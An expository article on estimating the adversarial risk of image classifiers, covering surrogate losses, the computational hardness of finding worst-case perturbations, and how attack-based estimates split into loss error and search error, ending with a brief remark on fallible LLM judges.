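# Surrogate losses for estimating adversarial risk: why the 0-1 loss is replaced and how the estimate departs from the true risk

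## What adversarial risk measures

Adversarial risk is the probability that a classifier errs when an adversary may alter each input slightly before classification. Researchers use it mostly for image classifiers, where an alteration too small for a person to notice can change the prediction. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network of useful size, so evaluators search for alterations that cause errors. They try to maximize a smooth function called a surrogate loss, which replaces the error count during the search, and then count the errors they found. For the images tested, this count is never too high, because every error counted is real, but it may be too low because the search can miss some damaging alterations.

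### Classifiers, margins and the 0-1 loss

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A neural network computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. For example, if a network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4.1 for cat, 3.2 for dog and −1.0 for ship, it predicts cat. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits, which here is 4.1 − 3.2 = 0.9. The margin is positive exactly when the prediction is correct.

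The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so it ignores the size of the margin. Ordinary risk is the expected 0-1 loss on a random input from the distribution the classifier faces, and accuracy is one minus this risk.

A definition of adversarial risk must specify whether a tie, meaning a margin of exactly zero, counts as an error. The strict rule counts it as one. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) uses a more lenient rule, which counts an error only when a wrong class scores strictly higher than the correct one. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) uses a single score whose sign gives the class, and counts a score of zero as an error for one class but not the other. The choice rarely changes the measured risk, but under the lenient rule a classifier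 that gave every class the same score on every input would count as perfectly robust.

A classifier with low ordinary risk can still fail on inputs very close to those in the test set. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. They then shifted the pixels by a quarter of the range between black and white, using the model's weights to decide whether each pixel went up or down. The error rate rose to 99%, although a person can still read the altered digits easily. An altered input like this is called an adversarial example if the classifier gets the original right and the altered version wrong.

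### The definition

Xia, Li and Li (2021), in *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, write adversarial risk in its common form:

R = E [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of ℓ₀₋₁(f(x′), y) ]

Here f is the classifier, and x is an input with correct label y. The expectation E is over pairs (x, y) drawn from the data distribution D. The perturbation set B(x, ε) contains the inputs the adversary may substitute for x, usually all those within distance ε of x.

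For each image x, the inner maximisation equals 1 if the model misclassifies at least one point in the perturbation set, and 0 otherwise. R is the average of this value over images, so it is the share of images with at least one error within the adversary's reach. Since x belongs to its own perturbation set, R is never below ordinary risk, and the two are equal at ε = 0. Robust accuracy is one minus R.

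Many of the published figures are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplanes, cats, trucks and so on), with 10,000 images reserved for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual limit is 8/255, which means the adversary may change each number by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. At this limit, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists a conventionally trained network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The highest "best known robust accuracy" listed there was 73.71% as of April 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust models on this track and puts the best ordinary accuracy of any CIFAR-10 model at 99.5%, about 26 percentage points above that robust accuracy.

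### The choices inside the definition

The 8/255 limit applies to each coordinate separately, which makes it a limit in the ℓ∞ norm. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line length of the whole change, for which the usual CIFAR-10 limit is 0.5. The two limits allow very different changes. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 limit. An ℓ2 adversary can instead change one colour value of one pixel by half its range, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

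Neither norm measures well how different two images look to people. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, and list other perturbation sets researchers have tried, including spatial distortions and colour changes.

Increasing ε cannot lower R, because the larger set contains the smaller one. A value of R is therefore meaningful only when the norm and ε are given. Goodfellow and colleagues justify a per-pixel limit by noting that digital images commonly store each value in 8 bits and discard anything finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. This argument only covers ε below 1/255. For a limit of 8/255, Croce and colleagues offer a different justification, which is that researchers choose thresholds at which the true label should stay the same throughout the set. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack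 a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. This is a reason to doubt that 8/255 represents practical attacks, but it does not affect R, which describes the classifier alone, without a detector.

R also depends on the data distribution D, which gets less discussion than it should. R on CIFAR-10 applies to photographs like those in CIFAR-10, and the same network may have quite a different R on pictures from another source, even with the same norm and ε.

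The assumption about labels matters most, because the formula compares the classifier's answer on the altered image x′ with y, the label of the original. If the alteration turns a picture of a horse into something people would call a bird, a classifier that answers "bird" still takes a loss of 1. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked how often this happens at 8/255. They showed three people and GPT-4 the altered versions of the 2,629 test images on which an attack had beaten their best model. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence, and 727 images failed this test. In 39% of the failures, most of the people picked the same wrong class as the network.

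About 7 of that model's 26 points of measured risk come from images whose labels arguably no longer fit. Dropping them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score only about 90% on the full set of altered images, assuming they got right everything the network got right. The exact share is uncertain because the study is small and its three participants all belonged to the research team. The results still give reason to doubt that an R of zero is a sensible target at 8/255.

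Other definitions handle the label differently. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) uses a reference classifier, such as a human observer, and excludes any alteration that changes the label the reference assigns. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes definitions by whether they compare the prediction on the altered input with the true label of that input, the classifier's prediction on the original, or the true label of the original. The formula for R uses the last of these. All three agree if the true label is constant over the perturbation set and the classifier is correct on the original input. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) finds no universally agreed definition even for two classes and an ℓ2 adversary, and derives conditions under which several formal definitions coincide.

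### From the worst case to the neighbourhood

R is an average of worst-case losses. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains how this combination arises, starting with a limitation of ordinary risk. A model with a low average loss may still do arbitrarily badly on a particular input, and in some deployments a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable. Worst-case risk addresses this by measuring the highest loss on any input that the data distribution can produce.

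With the 0-1 loss, the worst-case risk is 0 if the classifier is right on every possible input and 1 otherwise. It is therefore 1 for the conventional CIFAR-10 network, which is wrong on about 5% of untouched images, and for every other entry on the leaderboard. Computing it for a model that might do better is infeasible, because the time needed for an exhaustive search can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. The search would also require knowing which inputs can occur and their correct labels, and that knowledge would make a classifier unnecessary.

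Uesato and colleagues therefore treat the local version as a proxy. If an example's label is known and ε is small enough for that label to hold throughout the neighbourhood, the search needs no further knowledge of the true labels, and standard optimisation methods can attempt it. However, a good result applies only to the neighbourhoods of particular examples. It doesn't cover inputs far from all of them or alterations outside the perturbation set. R is also an average, so even a value of 0.1% leaves one input in a thousand open to the catastrophic failure that motivated the measure.

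Uesato and colleagues state that adversarial risk, the local measure, is a lower bound on worst-case risk, the global one. This holds because their neighbourhoods contain only points that the data distribution can produce. In practice, evaluators search the whole ℓ∞ box, which is full of speckled images that no camera would take, and there the bound can fail. A classifier could be right on every natural image, for a worst-case risk of 0, yet misclassify a speckled image in the box around each one, for an adversarial risk R of 1. Whether those errors matter depends on whether anyone can feed the classifier altered files.

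### A linear classifier, solved exactly

The inner maximisation has an exact closed-form solution for binary linear classifiers. Such a classifier has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and predicts the sign of a single score w·x + b, which is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. The product y(w·x + b) serves as the margin.

Let the adversary add a change δ whose coordinates all lie between −ε and ε. The new margin is y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ). The second term is a sum with one piece per coordinate, and the pieces do not interact, so the adversary can push each one down separately. The piece for coordinate i is lowest when δᵢ has size ε and the opposite sign to y times wᵢ, and it then equals −ε|wᵢ|. Adding up the pieces gives

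worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

If w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the input x = (1, 0.5) with label y = +1 has a margin of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The absolute values of the weights sum to 3.

| ε | Worst input in the set | Worst margin | Inner maximum of the 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | (0.4, 1.1) | −0.3 | 1 |

At ε = 0.4 the margin is at least 0.3 everywhere in the square around x, which proves that this input is safe, as a failed search for an adversarial example would not. At ε = 0.5 the worst margin is exactly zero, which the strict rule counts as an error. The result also depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 limit the adversary can lower the margin by at most ε times the Euclidean length of w (about 2.24). At ε = 0.6 that leaves a margin of 0.16, so the input is safe under the ℓ2 limit, although it counts as an error under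 the square limit with the same ε.

The classifier's adversarial risk is therefore the share of inputs whose original margin is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and one pass over the data is enough to compute it.

The formula also accounts for the collapse on the 3s and 7s. With n coordinates and an average absolute weight of m, the margin drops by εmn, although no pixel has moved by more than ε. Hundreds of small pushes in the right directions add up to a large one. (Goodfellow and colleagues print a training loss based on the same idea in which the label multiplies the penalty too. That is right only for y = +1; the penalty has to count against the classifier whichever the class.)

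In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others. The worst-case perturbation therefore can't be found one pixel at a time, and computing adversarial risk exactly is intractable in general.

### Error from a finite test set

Even if the inner maximisation is exact, an evaluator has only a finite set of images, not the distribution D. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) distinguishes the population adversarial risk, an expectation over D, from the average over n examples. If the images are a random sample not used in training, each contributes an independent 0 or 1, so the standard error of the average, its typical distance from the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the robust accuracy.

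At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 images and 0.5 points on 10,000. The customary 95% range extends two standard errors either way, or about 3 points and 1 point respectively. Xia and colleagues accordingly use 1,000 images while trying out thousands of candidate losses, and the entire test set for the final figures. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the RobustBench test for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, uses 5,000 images. With that many images, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 0.7 points.

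The condition about training matters in practice. Yin and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network with about 96% robust accuracy on its training images but only 47% on the test images.

Sampling error also makes it hard to rank models with similar scores. The ninth and tenth models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard score 67.73% and 67.31%, less than one standard error apart. Both were tested on the same images, so some of the sampling error cancels when they are compared, but a gap this small still deserves little weight.

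Sampling error can go in either direction, and it shrinks as the test set grows. An imperfect search can only make the estimate too low, and adding test images does not correct this. Uesato and colleagues note that the average loss on ordinary test images is an unbiased estimate of ordinary risk, while the loss under a particular attack is biased downwards from adversarial risk.

MeanSparse, the most robust model in Bunzel's survey, keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, the fixed battery of four attacks that serves as the standard test. RobustBench also records a different attack that lowers the same model's accuracy to 73.10%. Both figures describe one model on one test set, so sampling variation cannot explain the gap. The 2.2-point difference comes from images that can be misclassified within the allowed perturbation, but for which AutoAttack failed to find the error. MeanSparse modifies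 the network that scored 73.71%, so the stronger attack also reverses the ranking of the two.

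## Why the worst-case 0-1 loss cannot be maximised directly

The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so an evaluator cannot use its gradient to search a perturbation set for the largest loss. A surrogate loss removes the flatness, but finding a misclassified point near an input is still computationally hard for neural networks, whatever loss the evaluator uses.

### A loss with no slope

Most attacks on neural networks follow a gradient, which lists how fast a function changes as each input coordinate changes. For the linear classifier from the previous section, with w = (2, −1), input (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.6, the 0-1 loss is 0 at the input and at every point close to it, so the gradient there is (0, 0). The gradient is also (0, 0) beyond the decision boundary, where the loss is 1 everywhere, and it doesn't exist on the boundary, where the loss jumps. The margin's gradient is useful because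 it shows that the margin falls when the first coordinate decreases and the second increases. Moving each coordinate by 0.6 in those directions gives the worst point, (0.4, 1.1).

Without a gradient, an evaluator could still guess at random, but this fails in high dimensions. In this square, the misclassified part is a triangle in one corner with 1/64 of the area, so random guessing would take about 64 tries on average. Now suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, all of the same size m. The adversary can lower the margin by 3,072εm, but a random point in the box typically changes it by only about 32εm (one standard deviation). If an input's margin is half of what the adversary can remove, a random guess would have to land 48 standard deviations from the mean to cause an error.

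Using the margin in place of the 0-1 loss gives the same worst-case error if the optimisation is exact, because Robey and colleagues prove that the point with the lowest margin also maximises the 0-1 loss. Gradient methods are not guaranteed to find that point in a neural network, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an attacker can use these methods to maximise the classification error directly.

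### Logic inside a network

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether some input that meets given linear constraints produces an output that meets others is NP-complete.

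NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the evidence is an input, and checking it means running the network once. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves one in polynomial time, meaning in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Such an algorithm would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

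The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations (together called literals) with OR. The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues turn any such formula into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Operation | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
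| NOT a | 1 − a | Swaps 0 and 1 |
| a OR b OR c | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) | 1 if any of the three is 1, otherwise 0 |
| AND of m clauses | Sum of the m clause values | m only if every clause is true |

The ReLU caps each clause at 1. Without the cap, a clause with three true literals could make up for a clause with none.

A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. The original proof adds a check meant to force every variable close to 0 or 1, but *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that every value in the range passes it. Every formula would then seem satisfiable, because setting every variable to ½ makes every literal ½, so each clause adds up to 1.5 and the OR computation returns 1.

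Sälzer and Lange repair the proof with the function |a − ½|, which two ReLUs can compute and which peaks only at 0 and 1. One version of their construction needs a single hidden layer and computes the score

s = (sum over variables of |a − ½|) − (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's literals))

With n variables, s reaches n/2 only if every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. If no assignment satisfies the formula and each clause has three different variables, s is at most n/2 − 1.

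This is easy to turn into an attack problem. One of Sälzer and Lange's examples is the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d), for which n/2 = 2. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a fixed logit of 1.5 and the wrong class the logit s. The original input is (½, ½, ½, ½) and the ℓ∞ limit is ½, so the adversary may choose any point whose coordinates are all between 0 and 1.

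| Point (a, b, c, d) | s | Margin | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½, ½), the original input | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), which breaks the second clause | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0), which satisfies every clause | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |

Any 3-SAT formula can be encoded as a network that has an adversarial example exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast algorithm that found the worst point for every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast.

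The point (1, 0, 1, 0) also shows why a usable gradient is not enough to find an error. No small move from there lowers the margin, because raising b reduces the penalty for the broken clause but lowers |b − ½| by the same amount. A gradient attack that reaches this point stops there, although changing b all the way to 1 would produce an error. An evaluator can try all 16 corners of the box when there are four variables, but with 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ corners.

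Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that the attack problem is NP-complete under the ℓ∞ norm and other ℓp norms. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) states that maximising the loss over a box of perturbations is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) for ReLU networks. Replacing the 0-1 loss with a smoother one therefore can't make the search easy in general.

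### Smaller networks and rougher answers

The problem is hard because the ReLUs can switch on and off in many combinations, up to 2ᵏ for k units. If an evaluator fixes which units are on, the network becomes linear, and linear programming, a fast standard method, can find the worst point consistent with that pattern. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a single linear program is enough when there are no ReLUs.

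The problem stays NP-hard even with only one hidden layer. It also stays NP-hard if every weight and constant must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves NP-completeness for networks with a single input and only four units per layer, provided the number of layers can grow. The proof encodes all the truth values as digits of one number, so that true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4. The problem is easy with one unit per layer, but the cases of two and three units remain open for arbitrary real inputs.

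For a fixed number of layers and input coordinates, an evaluator can list in polynomial time every region on which the network is linear, but the degree of the polynomial grows with both numbers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

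Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard. Such an approximation, however loose, would distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, which is already hard to do.

In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) consider the size of the smallest damaging perturbation instead. Suppose an algorithm guarantees that no error lies within distance r, while the nearest error is at distance r₀. They show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always keep the ratio r₀/r below about ln n, where n is the number of neurons; for 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. Their proof uses the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. It applies only to the ℓ1 norm, which sums the sizes of the changes to all coordinates, and not to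 the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits that most evaluations use.

### Worst cases and trained networks

All these theorems concern algorithms that must work on every network, including ones built to encode logic puzzles, so they do not show that a network trained on photographs is hard to attack or verify. A particular trained network could have a structure that makes the search easy, but nobody has proved whether trained networks usually do.

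The hard cases do not depend on perfectly balanced weights, which training would never produce. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) takes networks whose weights and constants lie between −1 and 1 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to each value. No exact method can have a polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed this way, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The hardness survives the noise because the gap between the construction's safe and unsafe cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses. However, these cases are still noisy versions of networks that an adversary designed, and the paper explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

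The experiments are more encouraging. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of trained aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, far too many to search through every pattern. On small networks, Weng and colleagues guaranteed safe distances within a factor of two to three of the exact ones.

Marro and Lombardi provide the most direct evidence about attacks, having run seven of them on small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared the distance to the nearest error each attack found with the exact distance to the nearest error. The best of the seven overestimated the distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. Overestimates of this size would affect few images at a fixed limit. With a 3% overestimate, an attack limited to 8/255 would miss only the images whose nearest error lies between about 7.77/255 and 8/255.

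This comparison is possible only where an exact method can finish, so it excludes the large networks at the top of the leaderboards. The 2.2-point gap between two attacks on MeanSparse suggests that the search is less reliable on such networks.

### Hardness in training

An attacker needs to find only one damaging input, but training a robust network requires finding weights for which no damaging input exists. Marro and Lombardi show that finding such weights is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, even if the network has to be robust around only one input. Researchers widely believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step.

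The theorem depends on which weights are allowed. A network with all its weights set to zero gives the same answer everywhere and is perfectly robust, so the task is hard only because the problem can rule out such solutions. Marro and Lombardi suggest that the asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking published defences. That may be part of the reason, but they also note that small changes to existing attacks were often enough, which suggests that the defences were also poorly tested.

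Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, identifies another difficulty when the weights are unknown too, because the equations then contain products of two unknowns. Wurm asks whether some weights within given ranges, together with some input, can produce a specified output. Answering this is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, whose standard verification problems are easy when the weights are fixed.

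Ordinary training already needs surrogate losses. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, cite a 2003 paper by Ben-David and colleagues for the result that minimising the number of training errors is intractable in general. This is true even of linear classifiers. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, linear programming will find one. If none does, the trainer has to choose which examples to misclassify, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of examples. The error count is also flat, since a tiny change in the weights usually changes no prediction.

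For linear classifiers, a surrogate can solve both problems. The hinge loss, which is the larger of zero and 1 minus the margin, is a convex function of the weights. Any local minimum is therefore a global one, and gradient methods can approach it. However, the weights with the lowest hinge loss may not be those with the fewest errors. An attacker who maximises a surrogate over the inputs of a neural network has no guarantee that a local maximum is global, and can get stuck, as at (1, 0, 1, 0).

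## How the estimate falls short: error from the loss and error from the search

Maximising a surrogate loss can go wrong in two ways: the surrogate may peak at a harmless point, or the search may never reach the peak. Xia and colleagues separate these errors by defining two quantities alongside R. Both measure the 0-1 loss at a point chosen using only a surrogate loss ℓₛ.

R′ = E [ ℓ₀₋₁(f(x′), y) ], where x′ maximises ℓₛ(f(x′), y) over B(x, ε)

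R″ = E [ ℓ₀₋₁(f(x′), y) ], where x′ = m(f, x, y, B, ε, ℓₛ)

Here m is the attack, the algorithm that the evaluator actually runs. R″ is usually the only one of the three that anyone can measure. R′ belongs to an imaginary evaluator who can always find the exact maximum of the surrogate. Inserting R′ between the other two splits the approximation error:

R − R″ = (R − R′) + (R′ − R″)

The loss error, R − R′, would remain even if the search were perfect. The search error, R′ − R″, comes from using a real algorithm instead of a perfect search. Uesato and colleagues call the total gap, R − R″, "obscurity".

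*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, also counts the gap between the norm ball and the set of images that people would find similar to the original. It assumes that the ball lies inside this set, so the gap can only make the estimate too low. The study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that this assumption fails at a radius of 8/255, since people gave some of the altered images a different label. R is defined above by the norm ball, so only the loss error and the search error remain.

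### Why the attack gives a lower bound

For each input, R uses the largest 0-1 loss in the perturbation set. The attack returns one point from that set, and the 0-1 loss there can't exceed the largest. Averaging over inputs preserves the inequality, so R″ ≤ R. The same argument shows R′ ≤ R.

This holds for any surrogate and any attack, however crude. It also holds when the evaluator runs several attacks and counts an input if any of them finds an error. Xia and colleagues use this property to compare losses without knowing R. For a fixed model and test set, the loss that yields the highest R″ has the smallest approximation error.

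The argument holds only if the returned point is permitted and the evaluator scores it with the true 0-1 loss. An attack with a bug that lets it move a pixel by 9/255 may find errors that R at 8/255 does not include. The 0-1 loss is needed because the classifier may still be right at a point where the surrogate loss is high.

### An example with four inputs

The most common surrogate is the cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The loss rises as p falls.

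Consider a classifier with ten classes and a test set of four inputs:

- The classifier gets input A wrong before any alteration, and also at the point with the highest cross-entropy.
- Input B has an error point nearby, where the correct class has probability 0.45 and one wrong class has 0.50. The cross-entropy there is 0.80. At another point the correct class has only 0.12, but the nine wrong classes share the rest evenly and get about 0.098 each. The classifier is still right, yet the cross-entropy is 2.12, the highest in the set.
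- Input C has an error at the global maximum of the cross-entropy, but the search stops at a local maximum where the classifier is right.
- Input D has no error anywhere in its perturbation set.

Suppose the search on B reaches the global maximum. The 0-1 losses are then:

| Input | Worst point in the set (R) | Exact maximiser of the cross-entropy (R′) | Point the attack returns (R″) |
|---|---|---|---|
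| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The loss error is 1/4 and comes entirely from B. The search error is also 1/4 and comes entirely from C. The evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 75% for a classifier whose true robust accuracy on these inputs is 25%.

B is possible because the cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, not on how the rest is divided among the wrong classes. With ten classes, the prediction can be wrong only if the correct class has probability at most 1/2, and it must be wrong if that probability is less than 1/10. A cross-entropy between ln 2 (0.69) and ln 10 (2.30) can therefore occur with either a correct or a wrong prediction. With two classes this range vanishes, and maximising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising the margin.

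Three classes are already enough to cause trouble, even for a linear classifier on two coordinates. Xia and colleagues give one with the logits 0.2a + 0.8b, 0.9a + 0.4b and 0.3a + 0.9b, where the first class is correct. Take the input (−0.5, 0.4) and let the adversary change each coordinate by up to 0.1:

| Corner of the square | Logits | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.4, 0.5) | 0.32, −0.16, 0.33 | Third class (wrong) | 0.967 |
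| (−0.4, 0.3) | 0.16, −0.24, 0.15 | First class (right) | 0.978 |

The second corner has the highest cross-entropy in the square because the second class's score rises there, relative to the correct class's, by more than the third class's falls. Checking the four corners is enough to find that maximum, so none of the error comes from the search. Minimising the margin instead would find the misclassification, consistent with the proof by Robey and colleagues that this choice leaves no error from the loss.

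### When a poor search helps

Suppose instead that the error point on B is a local maximum of the cross-entropy, and the attack happens to start near it and gets stuck there. The attack then returns an error on B, so R″ rises to 1/2 and equals R′. The search error is now zero even though the search missed the global maximum on both B and C, because the missed error on C adds 1/4 and the error found on B subtracts 1/4.

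If the attack also finds the error on C, R″ rises to 3/4, which equals R. The search error is then −1/4 and cancels the loss error of 1/4. So either R′ or R″ can be larger, and an estimate can be exactly right even when both the loss and the search are flawed. Improving the optimiser can also make the estimate worse, because more steps or a better way of escaping local maxima could move the attack on B from the error to the harmless point.

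How much this matters depends on which point the attack returns. Many attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the point back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks returned the last point visited, even if the attack had passed through an error earlier. They recommend returning the best point found instead. An attack that tests every visited point with the 0-1 loss would count B as soon as it reached an error, even if the cross-entropy then led it elsewhere. The result is still a lower bound, provided every point it counts is in the perturbation set.

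### Two ambiguities around R′

The formula for R′ assumes that the surrogate has a single maximiser. Suppose B's perturbation set contains one more point where the correct class has probability 0.12 but a wrong class has 0.50. The classifier gets this point wrong, and the cross-entropy there is also 2.12. R′ is then 1/2 or 3/4, depending on which tied point one picks.

Any fixed rule for breaking ties, such as always picking an error if there is one, makes R′ well defined, and R′ ≤ R under every such rule. R and R″ don't need a rule, because R doesn't depend on the surrogate and the attack returns a single point. Ties don't affect R′ if the surrogate is the margin, because tied points then have the same margin and so are either all errors or all correct.

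R′ is also easy to confuse with the surrogate adversarial risk, which is the expected maximum of the surrogate itself:

E [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of ℓₛ(f(x′), y) ]

Adversarial training tries to minimise this quantity, the surrogate adversarial risk. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) defines it separately from R, which it calls the adversarial classification risk. If the highest cross-entropies for A, B, C and D are 3.00, 2.12, 2.53 and 0.51, the surrogate adversarial risk is their average, 2.04, while R′ is the share of errors at the four points where those highest values occur, or 1/2. Uesato and colleagues use "surrogate adversarial risk" differently, for the loss at the points that a particular attack returns, which is R″ when the loss is the 0-1 loss.

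Like the surrogate adversarial risk, R′ has the weakness that it can change when no prediction does. Multiplying all the logits of the ten-class classifier by ten leaves every prediction and R unchanged. But it raises the cross-entropy at B's error point from 0.80 to 1.35 and lowers it at the harmless point from 2.12 to 0.77, so exact maximisation now ranks the error point above the harmless one. The loss error thus depends on how confident the classifier is, as well as on where it is wrong.

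### The gap on real networks

Measuring the approximation error requires the exact R. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports it for four small networks of the same design, trained to recognise MNIST digits under different ℓ∞ limits. For every test image, an exact solver either found an error or proved there was none.

| Limit ε | Risk found by PGD (R″) | Exact risk (R) | Difference in percentage points |
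|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 |

At the largest limit, PGD missed a fifth of the images that count towards R. It was far more likely to miss an image if the nearest error lay close to the limit. The differences are the sum of loss error and search error, and the table doesn't show how much comes from each.

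*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an image of an eight for which the worst point PGD found was still classified as an eight, while an exact solver found a point that the network classified as a two. That point was in a corner of the box of allowed perturbations. PGD missed it because its steps were too long, which made it bounce between the edges of the box. This is search error, and smaller steps could have fixed it.

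Evidence of loss error on larger networks is less direct. Xia and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network using PGD on the cross-entropy, and found that some failed attacks raised the cross-entropy at least as much as successful ones. In the ten failures with the largest increases, the network spread its probability over many classes and no wrong class stood out. These failures resemble the harmless point near B. However, those images may have had no misclassified point within the allowed perturbation, in which case there was no loss error.

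A second experiment in the same paper does show missed errors. It tested five robustly trained networks at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.024, or about 6/255. With the cross-entropy alone, five attacks together left accuracies of 61.6% to 62.9%. Adding 21 other losses lowered these to 55.8% to 57.8%, so the cross-entropy attacks had missed errors on 5 or 6 images in every hundred. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the surrogate and the 0-1 loss. That is probably part of the explanation, but the added losses also raised the number of attacks per image from five to 110, and some of the new errors may come from the extra attempts.

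The two errors are hard to separate in practice because the choice of loss affects both. Xia and colleagues, who searched automatically for better losses in the later paper, plotted several losses around images where a standard loss had failed and a new one had succeeded. In one case, maximising the cross-entropy did not lead to a misclassification. In another, the standard loss agreed with the 0-1 loss, but 100 steps of PGD failed to reach its maximum. The new loss succeeded there because it was easier to maximise, which reduced the search error.

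### When the test of error is itself fallible

The lower bound relies on an exact test of error. For an image classifier, the test compares the predicted class with the label. Measuring how often an adversary can get a harmful answer out of a language model can mean reading thousands of answers, which is slow and expensive, so evaluators commonly let another language model, called a judge, decide which answers are harmful. The judge sometimes marks harmless answers as harmful and harmful answers as harmless.

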